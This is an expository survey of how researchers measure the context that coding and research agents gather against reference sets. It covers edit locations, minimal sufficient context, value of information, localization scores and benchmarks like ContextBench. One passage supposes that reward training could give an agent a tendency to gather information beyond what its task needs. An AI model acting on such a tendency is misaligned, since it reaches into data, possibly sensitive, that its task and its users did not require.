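# Measuring how much of an agent's gathered context a task requires

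## What it means for a task to require context

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching, reading and changing the files of a software project and for running tests. A research agent does similar work on documents, mostly web pages, and then writes a report. Both read a lot before they produce anything, and much of what they read never appears in the result. For example, a coding agent may read twelve files and change two. Whether the other ten reads were wasteful depends on what it means for a task to "require" a file. Researchers use that word in at least four senses, and the same run can look efficient under one and wasteful under another.

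### How agents gather context

*TrajMark* (2026), a paper on proving who owns the records of agent runs, describes how a coding agent runs in a loop. In each cycle, the program reads the state of the repository (the folder that holds a project's code), gets the next decision from the language model, executes a tool, and records the action and its result. This step-by-step record is called the trajectory.

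*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command. Search commands look for file names or for text inside files, and return at most 50 results. A scrollable viewer shows up to 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines, and a syntax checker rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. The agent can also run programs, including tests, and the model sees the output before it chooses the next command.

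The gathered context of a run is all the content the agent received from files, searches or documents. *RepoMirage* (2026), a study of how agents reason about repositories, sorts commands into search, read, edit and test, and counts a file as accessed only if the agent inspected its contents. A directory listing with three thousand names therefore adds no files to the count. By the same reasoning, the matching lines that a text search returns are part of the gathered context, since the agent has seen them.

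How much agents explore varies widely. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs. On a shared set of 110 Python tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6, in the same harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) but at different effort settings. Reading files made up 23 to 32 percent of the compared models' actions. Raising the effort setting for Claude Opus 4.8 from low to the highest level increased its average from 31.3 actions to 54.4, and exploring and reading accounted for about 13 of the additional 23. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the task alone does not determine how much an agent reads.

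Research agents have fewer tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines them with three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, a fetch returns the page itself, and the agent writes its report from the evidence it has gathered. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes the same loop as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing until the agent can write a report with sufficient confidence. This makes it harder to establish what material a task requires than in coding, where the repository is a closed collection and tests show whether a repair works. The web is open-ended, and evaluators judge a report on matters of degree, namely its grounding in the evidence, its consistency across sources and its completeness.

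### The SWE-bench task and the scores for gathered context

Much of the evidence on coding agents rests on one task format. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that the developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that turned at least one failing test into a passing one. Each task has four parts:

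- the issue, which is the text of a bug report or feature request;
- the repository as it stood before the repair;
- the reference patch, which is the code change that the developers accepted;
- the tests, some of which fail before the repair and pass after it, while others check that existing functions still work.

The agent receives the issue and the repository and submits a patch. An evaluation program applies the patch and runs the tests. If all of them pass, the agent has resolved the issue, even if its patch differs from the reference patch. The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves.

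Agents mostly read early in a run because they must find a small amount of relevant code in a large repository. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has 3,010 non-test files containing 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch edits 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. The agent must therefore use a short description to find less than 0.01% of the lines.

To score the gathered context, researchers compare it with a reference set: the files, functions or lines that they treat as necessary for the task. If G is the gathered context and R the reference set, then

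precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the gathered context that lies in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the agent gathered. F1, their harmonic mean, is low if either is low. An agent that opened every file in a 3,010-file repository to make a two-file repair would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0007. An agent that opened only one of those two files would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

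The scores depend on the unit of counting. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for how coding agents retrieve code, computes all three scores by files, by blocks (classes and functions) and by lines. If an agent displays a whole 400-line file and 20 of those lines are in the reference set, its precision is 1 by files and 0.05 by lines. File counts have also become a less accurate measure of what an agent saw, because newer models more often read only part of a file. Badertdinov and Golubev found that, under a generic harness, one common command for displaying a range of lines made up 6.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's reads and 57.7 percent of Claude Opus 5's.

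### Why a surplus matters

The plainest reason to measure how much context a task requires is cost. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, note that the cost of running a model grows roughly with the amount of context. Context is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Sam-Bodden's *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), a model shown the whole of each file that the repair touches used about 94,000 tokens of context per resolved issue. When shown little more than the code to be edited, it used about 19,000, partly because the shorter version also revealed where to edit.

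Extra context can also make results worse. In the original SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 more automatically retrieved files. On average, the share of the right files that were included rose from 30 to 51 percent, but the resolve rate fell from 1.96 to 1.22 percent. Claude 2 is weak by present standards, but Jia and colleagues saw the same tendency with GPT-5.2 and two other recent models, which resolved more issues after a filter cut most of the supporting code.

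Agents may also read sensitive data that a task doesn't require. An agent repairing a date parser in a company's repository may open a configuration file containing passwords, or test data copied from customers' records. The contents then reach the model and the logs, whether or not they helped with the repair. Organizations commonly restrict workers to the data a job requires, but they can't hold an agent to that rule without knowing which data its task required.

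If developers reward an agent for finished tasks, and it keeps gathering context when more earns no reward, then training has given it a tendency to seek information that the reward does not explain. A large number of reads is weak evidence of this tendency, because an agent without it may also read a lot when it does not know where the bug is or judges poorly when to stop. *Before Agents Decide* (2026), an essay on how agents collect evidence, describes agents' own judgment of whether the available evidence is adequate as underdeveloped.

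### Four meanings of "required"

A bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how much the meanings can differ. Jia and colleagues use it as their main illustration. Matplotlib miscalculated a figure's resolution on Apple computers, and the developers fixed this by adding one statement to figure.py that looks up a stored value named "_original_dpi".

**Changed by the fix.** In this sense, the task required figure.py, or just the place in it where the new statement went. Every SWE-bench task comes with a reference patch, so researchers can identify this set without extra work or anyone's judgment. The set leaves out anything the developers had to understand but did not change. Jimenez and colleagues, who built SWE-bench, warned that the edited files may not contain all the context needed for a repair. The set can also be too large, since a long file may matter for only one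 line, or it can be wrong, if the agent finds a valid repair somewhere else.

Context is **sufficient** if a given model can complete the task from it alone. In the Matplotlib case, a model repaired the bug using a line that divides the figure's resolution by the screen's pixel ratio, a line the developers' patch does not touch. The smallest context that Jia and colleagues extracted for this bug contained that line but not the name "_original_dpi", on which the developers' repair relies. A sufficient context may also include any amount of unneeded material, as long as that material does not mislead the model.

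A sufficient set is **minimal** if removing any single piece makes it insufficient. This definition comes closest to the everyday idea that a task needs certain things and no others. The expert annotations in *ContextBench* are meant to fall between sufficient and minimal. Developers trace outward from the reference patch, mark code that should be sufficient, and cut what looks redundant to them, but they don't test whether each remaining piece can be removed.

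A file was **worth looking up at the time** if the agent had reason to expect, before opening it, that it would help. A file can meet this standard even if it fails all of the other tests. For example, an engineer who suspects a caching module, opens it and finds no bug has ruled out a possible cause, even though no line of that module will appear in the patch or in any minimal set.

### Minimal sufficient context

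Jia and colleagues give the formal definition. Let I be the description of the issue, F the location of the fault, C the code that a retrieval system has collected, and T the tests. Write S(X) = 1 if the model, given I, F and a subset X of C, generates a patch that passes T, and S(X) = 0 if it does not. A subset X is then a minimal sufficient context if

S(X) = 1, and S(X \ {e}) = 0 for every element e of X,

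where X \ {e} means X without the element e. The elements are pieces of code such as functions, class headers and blocks of statements. A search that deletes pieces and reruns the tests can find such a set.

The condition covers only the removal of one piece at a time. Jia and colleagues chose it because finding the smallest sufficient set would require trying every subset, which is infeasible when 50 pieces of code have about 10^15 subsets. A set can therefore meet the definition and still contain pieces the model doesn't need. Suppose that function A is all the model needs, and that B and C are two halves of an unrelated mechanism. Given A with only B or only C, the model misinterprets the half it has and writes a bad patch. Given all three, it interprets the mechanism correctly and doesn't change it. Removing any one piece from {A, B, C} then makes the model fail, so the set counts as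 minimal, although A alone would have been enough. Such cases can arise because adding code sometimes makes the model perform worse.

A task can also have more than one minimal set. Jia and colleagues give the case of two helper functions, either of which would enable a correct patch. If a model needs file A and either B or C, then {A, B} and {A, C} are both minimal, and "the task required B" is neither plainly true nor plainly false. An agent that has read all three files can lose either B or C without harm, as long as the other remains. If an experimenter removes one file at a time and restores it before removing the next, both B and C will therefore seem unnecessary. If the removals are cumulative, one of the two will be kept, and the order of removal will determine which. Research agents face this problem more often because web pages overlap heavily in what they report.

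Every such set is also specific to a model. A model that learned a popular library during training can write a call to it from memory, while another would have to see the definition. Skill matters too. Jia and colleagues ran a condition in which the model received the issue and the fault location but no supporting code. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.2 resolved 262 this way and Qwen3-Coder-Next resolved 193. For each task a model resolved, the empty set was sufficient for that model, so any supporting file would have been surplus by this standard. There is some evidence that different models need similar context, though it falls well short of showing that they need the same context. Jia and colleagues found minimal sets with one model, trained a filter on them, and found that the filter helped three other models. They take this as a sign that the sets capture real dependencies in the code,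 but grant that the truly minimal context may differ between models.

Because a model's output varies between attempts, researchers must also decide how many successes make a context sufficient. *ContextBench* accepts a context if at least one of several attempts, for example five, passes the tests. Jia and colleagues require at least half to pass. If a model given a particular context has a 20% chance of passing on each of five independent attempts, that context would count as sufficient with a probability of 0.67 under the first rule and 0.06 under the second.

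The definition also takes the fault location F as given, which matters a great deal for judging agents. The model in these experiments starts from the place where the bug is, or is likely to be. Sam-Bodden separates two jobs an agent has to do, finding where the work happens and knowing enough to edit correctly once there, and his experiments also hand over the location to isolate the second job. A minimal set found this way contains what the model needs for editing and excludes all the reading an agent does to find the location, even if the agent searches well.

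### Hindsight and foresight

*Before Agents Decide* compares reading a file to rotating a whole Rubik's cube in the hand, which reveals another side without changing the puzzle. Editing is like turning a face, which does change it. The finished patch shows only the edits, and judging a read requires asking what the agent could expect to learn from it. *CaRT* (2025), a paper on teaching models to recognize when they have enough information, describes a choice at every step between continuing to gather information and stopping to answer.

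Decision theory offers a criterion for that choice, the value of information. Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) considers the probabilities and the economic stakes of a decision together, and so assigns a numerical value to the removal or reduction of any uncertainty. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt the idea to language-model agents that can question a user before they act. The same formulas fit an agent that can open a file before it writes a patch. Let θ be the true state of affairs (here, what causes the bug and where), b the agent's present beliefs about θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of final action a if θ is true. The value of acting at once is the expected worth of the best available action:

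V(b) = max over a of E[U(θ, a)], with θ distributed according to b

Opening file q could reveal various contents y, each with a probability p(y | q, b), and each would lead to revised beliefs b_y. The value of the read is the average value of acting afterwards, less the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b), summed over y

If c is the penalty for a read, the agent should open the file with the highest VoI(q) − c, and stop when this difference isn't positive for any file. If a resolved issue is worth 1 and a failure 0, V(b) is the agent's probability of success, and a read is justified when it is expected to raise that probability by more than c. The sum runs over everything the file might have contained and doesn't single out its actual contents, which are all that a reference set can reflect.

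In the classical theory, information never has negative value, setting aside the resources used to get it, because a decision maker can always ignore it. The results on distraction show that language models do not reliably ignore what they have read, so the downsides of a read have to include the chance that it misleads the model.

A small case shows how much irrelevant reading this standard permits. Ten files are equally likely to contain a bug, exactly one does, and the agent recognizes the bug when it sees it. A perfect searcher never opens a file twice and stops on finding the bug. It is equally likely to finish after one file, after two, and so on up to ten, so on average it opens

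(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 files.

One of these contains the bug. The other 4.5 reads are irrelevant but not excessive, because no strategy with the same knowledge could have avoided them. Measured against a reference set that contains only the faulty file, the searcher has a recall of 1 in every run and an average precision of 0.29. Treating low precision as a sign of needless gathering would therefore penalize an agent that made no mistake.

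Prior knowledge changes the allowance. Suppose the issue includes an error message that makes one file the right one with probability 0.91, and each of the other nine with probability 0.01. The best strategy is to open the likely file first, which lowers the expected number of openings to 1.45. An agent that ignored the message and searched in random order would still open 5.5 files on average, and about four of them would now be excess, even though its trajectory could be identical to one from the case without the message.

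The case also exposes a weakness in the rule as Dong and colleagues apply it, which is that it looks only one step ahead. If the agent cannot repair the bug without finding it, the first of the ten reads raises the probability of success by 0.1, so under the rule, the agent should skip that read if its cost exceeds 0.1. But searching until the bug is found takes 5.5 reads on average and ends in success, so the search is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.18 per read. At costs between 0.1 and 0.18, an agent following the one-step rule would give up on a worthwhile search. Reads are often valuable as part of a sequence, so judging them one at a time can wrongly classify them as excessive.

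The criterion is hard to apply to real runs. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents question a person who holds missing facts. Each task is an optimization problem, so a solver can compute the exact value of a fact as regret, the loss relative to the best plan that can arise if the fact stays unknown. Some of the facts are controls that leave the best plan unchanged. But nobody has such a solver for a repository with thousands of files, and a trajectory records what an agent did but not the probabilities it acted on.

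A surplus is gathered context outside a reference set, and it can be counted after the run. Excess gathering is gathering more than the task required, given what the agent knew when it chose to look. A surplus may include no excess, because the agent may have had good reason to open files that proved unnecessary. An agent may also open a file for no reason and find that it is essential, in which case a comparison with the reference set would count the read as good.

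### An example with twelve files

A hypothetical run shows how the measures differ. An agent opens 12 files and resolves the issue. The reference patch changes 2 of them. Experts mark 5 files as necessary, all of which the agent opened. Removal tests take files away for as long as the model still succeeds, which leaves 3. For simplicity, the example assumes that the 2 changed files are among these 3, and that all 3 are among the 5 the experts marked.

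| Reference set | Files in the set | Opened files outside it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by the reference patch | 2 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Left by removal tests | 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Marked by experts | 5 | 7 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, but its surplus ranges from 7 to 10 files. The table omits the number of files that were worth opening at the time, because the facts so far do not determine it. If the issue named the faulty function and the agent then went on to open unrelated files, most of the 7 files outside the experts' set could be excess. But if the issue described only a symptom that a dozen modules might have caused, perhaps none of them were excess.

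## Edit locations and fault-localization accuracy

The easiest reference set to build is the set of places that the reference patch changed. Researchers use it mostly to study localization, which means finding where in the code to make a change.

### The "oracle" setting in SWE-bench

When Jimenez and colleagues tested models in 2023, a retrieval program chose files and placed them in the model's input with the issue, so the models did not explore the repository themselves. The ordinary version used BM25, a formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. The researchers compared this with an "oracle" setting, in which the model received exactly the files that the reference patch edits. Claude 2 resolved 4.8 percent of the issues with the oracle files and 1.96 percent with the files BM25 chose. With room for 27,000 tokens, BM25 retrieved none of the edited files in almost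 half of the tasks.

In the oracle setting, the model received the full text of each file it needed to edit. Jimenez and colleagues called this less realistic because an engineer may not know in advance which files to edit. When they cut each file down to the edited lines and 15 lines on each side, Claude 2's resolve rate rose to 5.9 percent. Some of that gain may have come from the hint about where to edit, so it doesn't prove that the omitted lines had distracted the model.

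Researchers still give models the files that the developers' patch modified. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark in which models make existing code run faster, stores these files and supplies them as "oracle context".

### How researchers score localization

A localization system usually returns a ranked list of files, functions or lines, with the likeliest first. Top-k accuracy is the share of tasks in which the first k entries contain the right places. If R_i is the set of places that the reference patch changed in task i, L_i(k) the first k entries of the system's list, and N the number of tasks, then

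Acc@k = (number of tasks in which R_i ⊆ L_i(k)) / N

*LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this strict rule, under which a system must list every changed place among its first k entries. Older research often used a looser one. *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019), for example, counts a bug as found if at least one faulty element is among the first k entries. Suppose a patch changes two functions, and a system ranks them first and fourth. The system succeeds at k = 1 under the looser rule, but under the strict rule it fails at k = 1 and k = 3 and succeeds at k = 5. Scores computed under different rules are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name.

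As with precision and recall, the score also depends on whether researchers count files, functions or lines.

Mean reciprocal rank uses only the first correct entry. If that entry has rank r_i in task i, then

MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i

A correct entry in first place contributes 1, and one in tenth place contributes 0.1. The system that ranked its two functions first and fourth would get 1 for that task.

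The third score, called EXAM, is the share of the code that a reader would inspect before reaching the fault. *A literature review on different types of empirically evaluated bug localization approaches* (2022) gives it as

EXAM = 100 × (statements examined) / (all statements in the program)

Researchers compute EXAM from the ranked list, assuming that a reader goes down it in order and stops at the fault. They don't observe anyone reading, so EXAM doesn't measure the context a reader actually gathered. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) prefers top-k counts, arguing that a developer looks at perhaps 5 or 10 entries and a repair program at the first 200 or so, while the rest of the list dominates the EXAM score.

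### Reaching the fault is not the same as repairing it

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested EXAM's assumption on people. They asked graduate students to repair one bug in a 2,403-line Tetris game and another in NanoXML, a 4,408-line XML-parsing library. Some students had a tool that listed the program's statements from most to least suspicious. The main experiment had 24 participants, and a follow-up had 10.

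The students often moved through the list out of order. They jumped more than one position in 37 percent of their moves and reversed direction about ten times on average. Of the ten participants who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the tool there. On average, participants spent 61 percent of their time inspecting more statements after they had first seen the fault. The logs don't show which of this later reading was useful, but Parnin and Orso concluded that the statement alone was not enough for the participants to understand the problem. An EXAM score would leave out all the reading done after the fault was first seen.

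In the follow-up, Parnin and Orso changed the fault's rank for some participants, moving the faulty Tetris statement down from position 7 to 35 and the NanoXML one up from 83 to 16. Neither change significantly affected repair time, but ten students and two bugs are too few to rule out a modest effect. Participants could also get around a bad rank, since four of them found another statement near the top of the list that was in the same function as the Tetris bug.

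Parnin and Orso also objected to measuring accuracy as the percentage of the program a developer must inspect. The faulty statement in NanoXML was ranked 83rd, which means inspecting only 1.8 percent of the program, but the tool did not help the participants with that bug. In an average SWE-bench repository of 438,000 lines, 1.8 percent would be about 7,900 lines.

Language models show a similar gap between finding where to edit and making the repair. Chen and colleagues kept the editing model and method fixed and replaced only the localization step. The share of tasks with all edit locations among the first five entries rose from 58 to 73 percent, but the share repaired on the first attempt rose only from 26.3 to 27.9 percent.

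### Results for language-model systems

LocAgent, built by Chen and colleagues, first turns a repository into a graph. The nodes are directories, files, classes and functions, and the links record containment, imports, calls and inheritance. An agent can then search by keyword, follow links and retrieve the full code of a node. On 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, LocAgent with Claude 3.5 reached 94 percent accuracy for files at k = 5 and 77 percent for functions at k = 10. BM25 reached 62 percent for files and 37 percent for functions. The evaluation excluded the other 26 tasks because their patches change no existing function.

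Chen and colleagues also built Loc-Bench, a set of 560 tasks that includes feature requests, security problems and slow code. Its bug reports date from after October 2024, to reduce the chance that the answers were in a model's training data. LocAgent's scores fell to 83 percent for files and 59 percent for functions on Loc-Bench, at the same values of k.

*CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) compared four systems using GPT-5.2 on 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human reviewers screened. In the paper's own system, also called CuraLoc, the main model makes only three decisions. It picks candidate files, uses short descriptions of their functions and classes to choose which code to fetch, and ranks the likely edit locations after reading that code. Agentless also follows fixed steps, while LocAgent and RepoSearcher let the model decide repeatedly what to look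 at next. All scores in the table are strict top-k accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| System | Functions, k = 1 | Functions, k = 10 | Files, k = 1 | Files, k = 10 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraLoc | 59.3 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 88.3 | 126,000 |
| RepoSearcher | 56.2 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 88.6 | 72,000 |
| LocAgent | 53.8 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 94.4 | 1,293,000 |
| Agentless | 39.6 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 81.9 | not available |

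No system could score above 74 percent in the first column, because only 335 of the 454 patches change a single function or class, and a list's first entry cannot contain two. RepoSearcher returns at most five functions, which limits its score at k = 10.

Issues that include images remain much harder to localize. On *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), a benchmark of such issues, the best system reached 39 percent accuracy for files at k = 5. Its accuracy at k = 10 fell from 83 percent on easy tasks to 3 percent on hard ones. Patches that change several places caused most of the difficulty.

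All these scores concern the list that a system submits. An agent may read the right function and leave it out of its answer, a failure that Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *A^2Agent*, measure directly. If E is the set of places the agent explored, Y the set the patch changed and O the set in its answer, their ratio is

|E ∩ Y ∩ O| / |E ∩ Y|

or the share of correct places the agent saw that it also reported. The reverse also happens, in that an agent can submit a short and accurate list after reading very widely. Kim and colleagues list results on SWE-bench Verified in which RepoSearcher, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a file recall of 89 percent and a precision of 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one configuration of the OpenHands harness, has 83 and 85 percent. The second system's answers contain far fewer wrong files, but this does not reveal how many files either system read.

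### What edit locations leave out

Warrier and colleagues describe a library that rejects a valid input. A public function receives the input, a helper transforms it and a validator checks it. If the validator applies the wrong rule, the fix belongs in the validator, but its callers can show the correct rule.

Suppose an agent has to change how a library validates dates. It may have to read the public function to learn which formats the library accepts, a settings file to find the definition of a constant the validator uses, and an existing test to see which dates the library must still reject. The patch then changes one line of the validator. A metric based on edit location would count the other three files as surplus, although an agent that skipped them could easily have written a patch that accepts invalid dates.

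Reading code that stays unchanged can help an agent find the code to change. In one run on SWE-bench Lite, CuraLoc ranked the right function first in 55.8 percent of tasks when it used short descriptions, and in 67.2 percent after the model had read the source code of the functions it had selected. The second ranking also let the model reason again, so reading may not account for the whole gain. On SWE-bench Verified, CuraLoc typically selected 22 to 25 functions and classes to read per task, while most of the patches changed only one.

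The gap also appears in successful repairs. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patch changed an average of 1.4 files, while the code that successful agents consulted spanned an average of 4.3.

In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) define needed context as what an agent should read next. In one of their tasks, the agent gets a description of a code change and must find the related tests. In another, it gets a finished edit and must find other files that the edit affects, with no credit for the edited file. Qin and Xie do not use the share of retrieved material outside their reference set as a main score, because useful files that nobody had judged would count as waste.

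In the earlier example with 12 opened files, recall was 2/2 and precision 2/12. How bad that looks depends partly on how a researcher combines the two numbers. The general form of F1 is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. *CodeGrep* (2026), which presents an agent trained to find files for other coding agents, uses β = 0.5. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compares β = 1 with β = 2 as training rewards. Applied to the 12 opened files, the formula gives 0.20 for β = 0.5, 0.29 for β = 1 and 0.50 for β = 2. None of these values depends on whether the other ten files held a definition the agent needed or had nothing to do with the bug.

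### When a different fix works

Since SWE-bench accepts any patch that passes the tests, an agent can fix a bug in a different place than the developers did. In the date example, it might change the helper so that it converts the date into a format the validator already accepts. If the helper and the validator are in different files, the two patches have no file in common.

Such a repair distorts both recall and precision. Suppose the agent that opened 12 files had opened only one of the two files the developers changed and had found a working fix in a third file. The file it repaired would count as surplus, and its recall would be 1/2 and its precision 1/12, although it had everything it needed for its repair.

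Parnin and Orso saw people do something similar. The Tetris bug came from setting the wrong number of orientations for the square block. Quite a few participants left that setting alone and changed the code that calculates rotations, which stopped the visible failure. Parnin and Orso regarded this as patching the failure without correcting the fault. Low recall can thus accompany either a sound alternative repair or a superficial one, and if both pass the tests, neither the resolve rate nor the localization score distinguishes them.

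### Missed places and surplus reading

Edit locations are most useful for diagnosing failures. If an agent's patch fails and the trajectory shows that the agent never opened the file the developers changed, poor searching is a likely cause. If it opened the file and still failed, the problem was probably in understanding or editing the code. Such misses are common even with a reference set based on reading. In 287 of Qin and Xie's tasks, the agents they logged opened none of the needed files 27 to 35 percent of the time.

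Recall does not measure surplus reading, because a system can raise it by returning more. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which studies models that write tests to reproduce bugs, reports BM25's results for different list lengths. Increasing the list from one file to thirty raised recall from 44 to 88 percent and lowered precision from 40 to 3 percent. Top-k accuracy limits how many locations a system can return, but not how much it reads to find them. LocAgent and CuraLoc found all the edited functions within ten entries about equally often, yet LocAgent used ten times as many tokens. That count covers every call to the model and includes repeated text each time it is sent, so the difference in distinct code read may be much smaller.

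In the 12-file example, the count of ten files outside the patch is at best an upper limit on how many of the files the agent opened were unnecessary. This limit assumes the agent needed both changed files, so it fails if a different fix would have worked without one of them.

Training on localization scores can also affect how much an agent reads. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, a run that performs no search loses 0.5 from its reward. Kim and colleagues reward an agent each time it finds a new location that the reference patch changed. Their reward discounts later gains but has no separate penalty for a read that finds nothing. If an agent trained this way reads widely, the reward alone may explain why.

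## Needed code marked by experts or taken from successful runs

A patch shows which code the developers changed, but not which other code they had to understand first. To include that code in a reference set, researchers have asked engineers to mark it, collected what successful agents read, or used a project's history to work out which file a developer needed next.

| Benchmark | Source of the reference set | Tasks | What the main scores measure |
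|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextBench* | Code that annotators traced from the reference patch | 1,136 | Code the agent lists before it submits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code that several successful runs read | 848 | Up to five regions that a system selects |
| Qin and Xie | Files that the developers' next step involved | 427, of which 82 have nothing to find | A ranked list of files |

### Code that annotators traced from the patch

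The tasks in *ContextBench* come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, software engineers with research experience read the issue and the reference patch, then followed the code's dependencies outward, for example from a changed function to the class it belongs to. They were told to mark only code strictly necessary to resolve the issue. They worked in a viewer that let them jump between definitions and uses, and they could not see one another's marks. Each annotation took 40 minutes on average, and the organizers capped the time for very large codebases.

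GPT-5 then writes five independent patches using only the marked code, which counts as sufficient if at least one patch passes all of the task's tests. Annotators settle the cases that keep failing.

This check can detect when a set is too small, but not when it is too large. It can also miss omitted code. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 repaired about half of the issues without any supporting code, so on tasks like those, a set might have passed even if annotators had left out every supporting function. *ContextBench* therefore claims only that its set is compact and has passed a sufficiency test. It also cautions against reading precision as a strict penalty for any additional code, since some of that code may also help.

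The choice of tasks limits what the benchmark can show about surplus reading. Its builders started with about 4,400 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed duplicates. They then cut the remaining 3,100 or so to 1,500 by dropping tasks that most models solve, tasks on which strong and weak models do about equally well, and tasks that need little context, typically those with fewer than four separate pieces of marked code. This filter removes many one-line bugs whose location is already given in the issue, and surplus reading would be easiest to recognize on those.

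Four models attempted some of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a small harness in which the model acts by running ordinary shell commands. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.530 |
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.472 |
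| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 0.364 |

One of the key findings listed on the ContextBench website is that language models favour recall over precision. Measured by lines, this is true of only half of the models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have higher precision than recall, whether measured by files, blocks or lines.

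The models with higher file recall also resolved more issues, while ranking them by file precision gives almost the reverse order. A comparison of five agents, all running GPT-5, gave a similar result. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest file precision (0.336) and the highest resolve rate (0.512). The agents differ in much more than how widely they read, so this doesn't show that wide reading caused the higher resolve rate, but it is a reason not to treat low precision as a sign of a poor search.

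### Reading that the agent's list leaves out

These precision scores probably cover only the context each agent reported using, not everything it read. Before an agent submits its patch, the harness prompts it to list the files and line ranges it used, and the formulas for precision and recall compare this final list with the annotators' set. The documentation from EuniAI, which hosts the benchmark's code, also lists measures of the trajectory separately from those of the "final context".

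The final context in *ContextBench* seems to include only the code an agent listed, not everything it viewed. Another of the benchmark's measures is the share of needed code that an agent saw but left off its list, which was between 18 and 44 percent for the four models. This share would have been zero if the final context had included everything an agent viewed. The benchmark's code repository gives a different impression, though, because it describes a pipeline that extracts file views from trajectories and then computes coverage and precision.

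Scoring only the files an agent lists at the end can hide most of its surplus. In the earlier example, the agent opened 12 files, including the 5 the experts had marked. If it lists those 5, its precision is 1.00, whereas precision over the files it opened would be 0.42. If it lists only the 2 files it changed, its precision is still 1.00 but its recall falls to 0.40, even though it read all 5 marked files. The scores measure how well an agent can identify the needed code afterwards, which it may do well even after reading half the repository.

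The agents also received different instructions. Mini-SWE-agent has the model list only the code it examined to create its patch, while SWE-agent has it list all source files it viewed or edited, except test files. Two identical runs could therefore produce lists of different lengths, so the wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference in precision between agents.

A smaller inconsistency is the unit of measurement. EuniAI's *Evaluation Pipeline*, a page of the same documentation, describes computing the overlap between stretches of code in bytes, which gives long lines more weight than short ones. The published results, however, are measured in lines.

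### Whether another patch would give another set

Annotators start from one patch, and a different patch might have led them to mark different code. To test this, the builders of *ContextBench* took 82 tasks that had at least two patches which passed the tests and did the same thing in different ways. They traced the needed code from each patch by the same procedure, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, this is

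J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.95. For comparison, two sets of 40 lines that have 39 lines in common score 39/41, which is also 0.95.

The result shows that the wording of a patch hardly matters. It doesn't cover repairs that work differently, such as the two in the earlier date-validation example, and the code traced from those could differ a great deal. The test also doesn't compare two annotators working on the same patch. A stable set may still be larger than necessary, because the similarity would remain high even if the procedure always added a base class that nobody needed.

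A bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests, shows that the repair an agent attempts can affect what it needs to know. When a user set a header to None, the library sent the word "None" instead of leaving the header out. The agent Prometheus had read the methods that store and look up headers in a special dictionary class, but not the method that creates the dictionary. Its patch passed the class a kind of input it could not accept, and 26 tests failed. The developers left the creation step alone and later filtered out the headers set to None. Prometheus's repair depended on knowing what the class accepts at creation, which an agent using the developers' repair would have little need to know.

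### Code that several successful runs read

Zhang and colleagues identify the needed code from agents' successful runs instead of annotators' tracing. Their 848 issues come from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. They kept an issue only if at least two runs by strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had resolved it. On average, they had 2.9 successful runs per issue.

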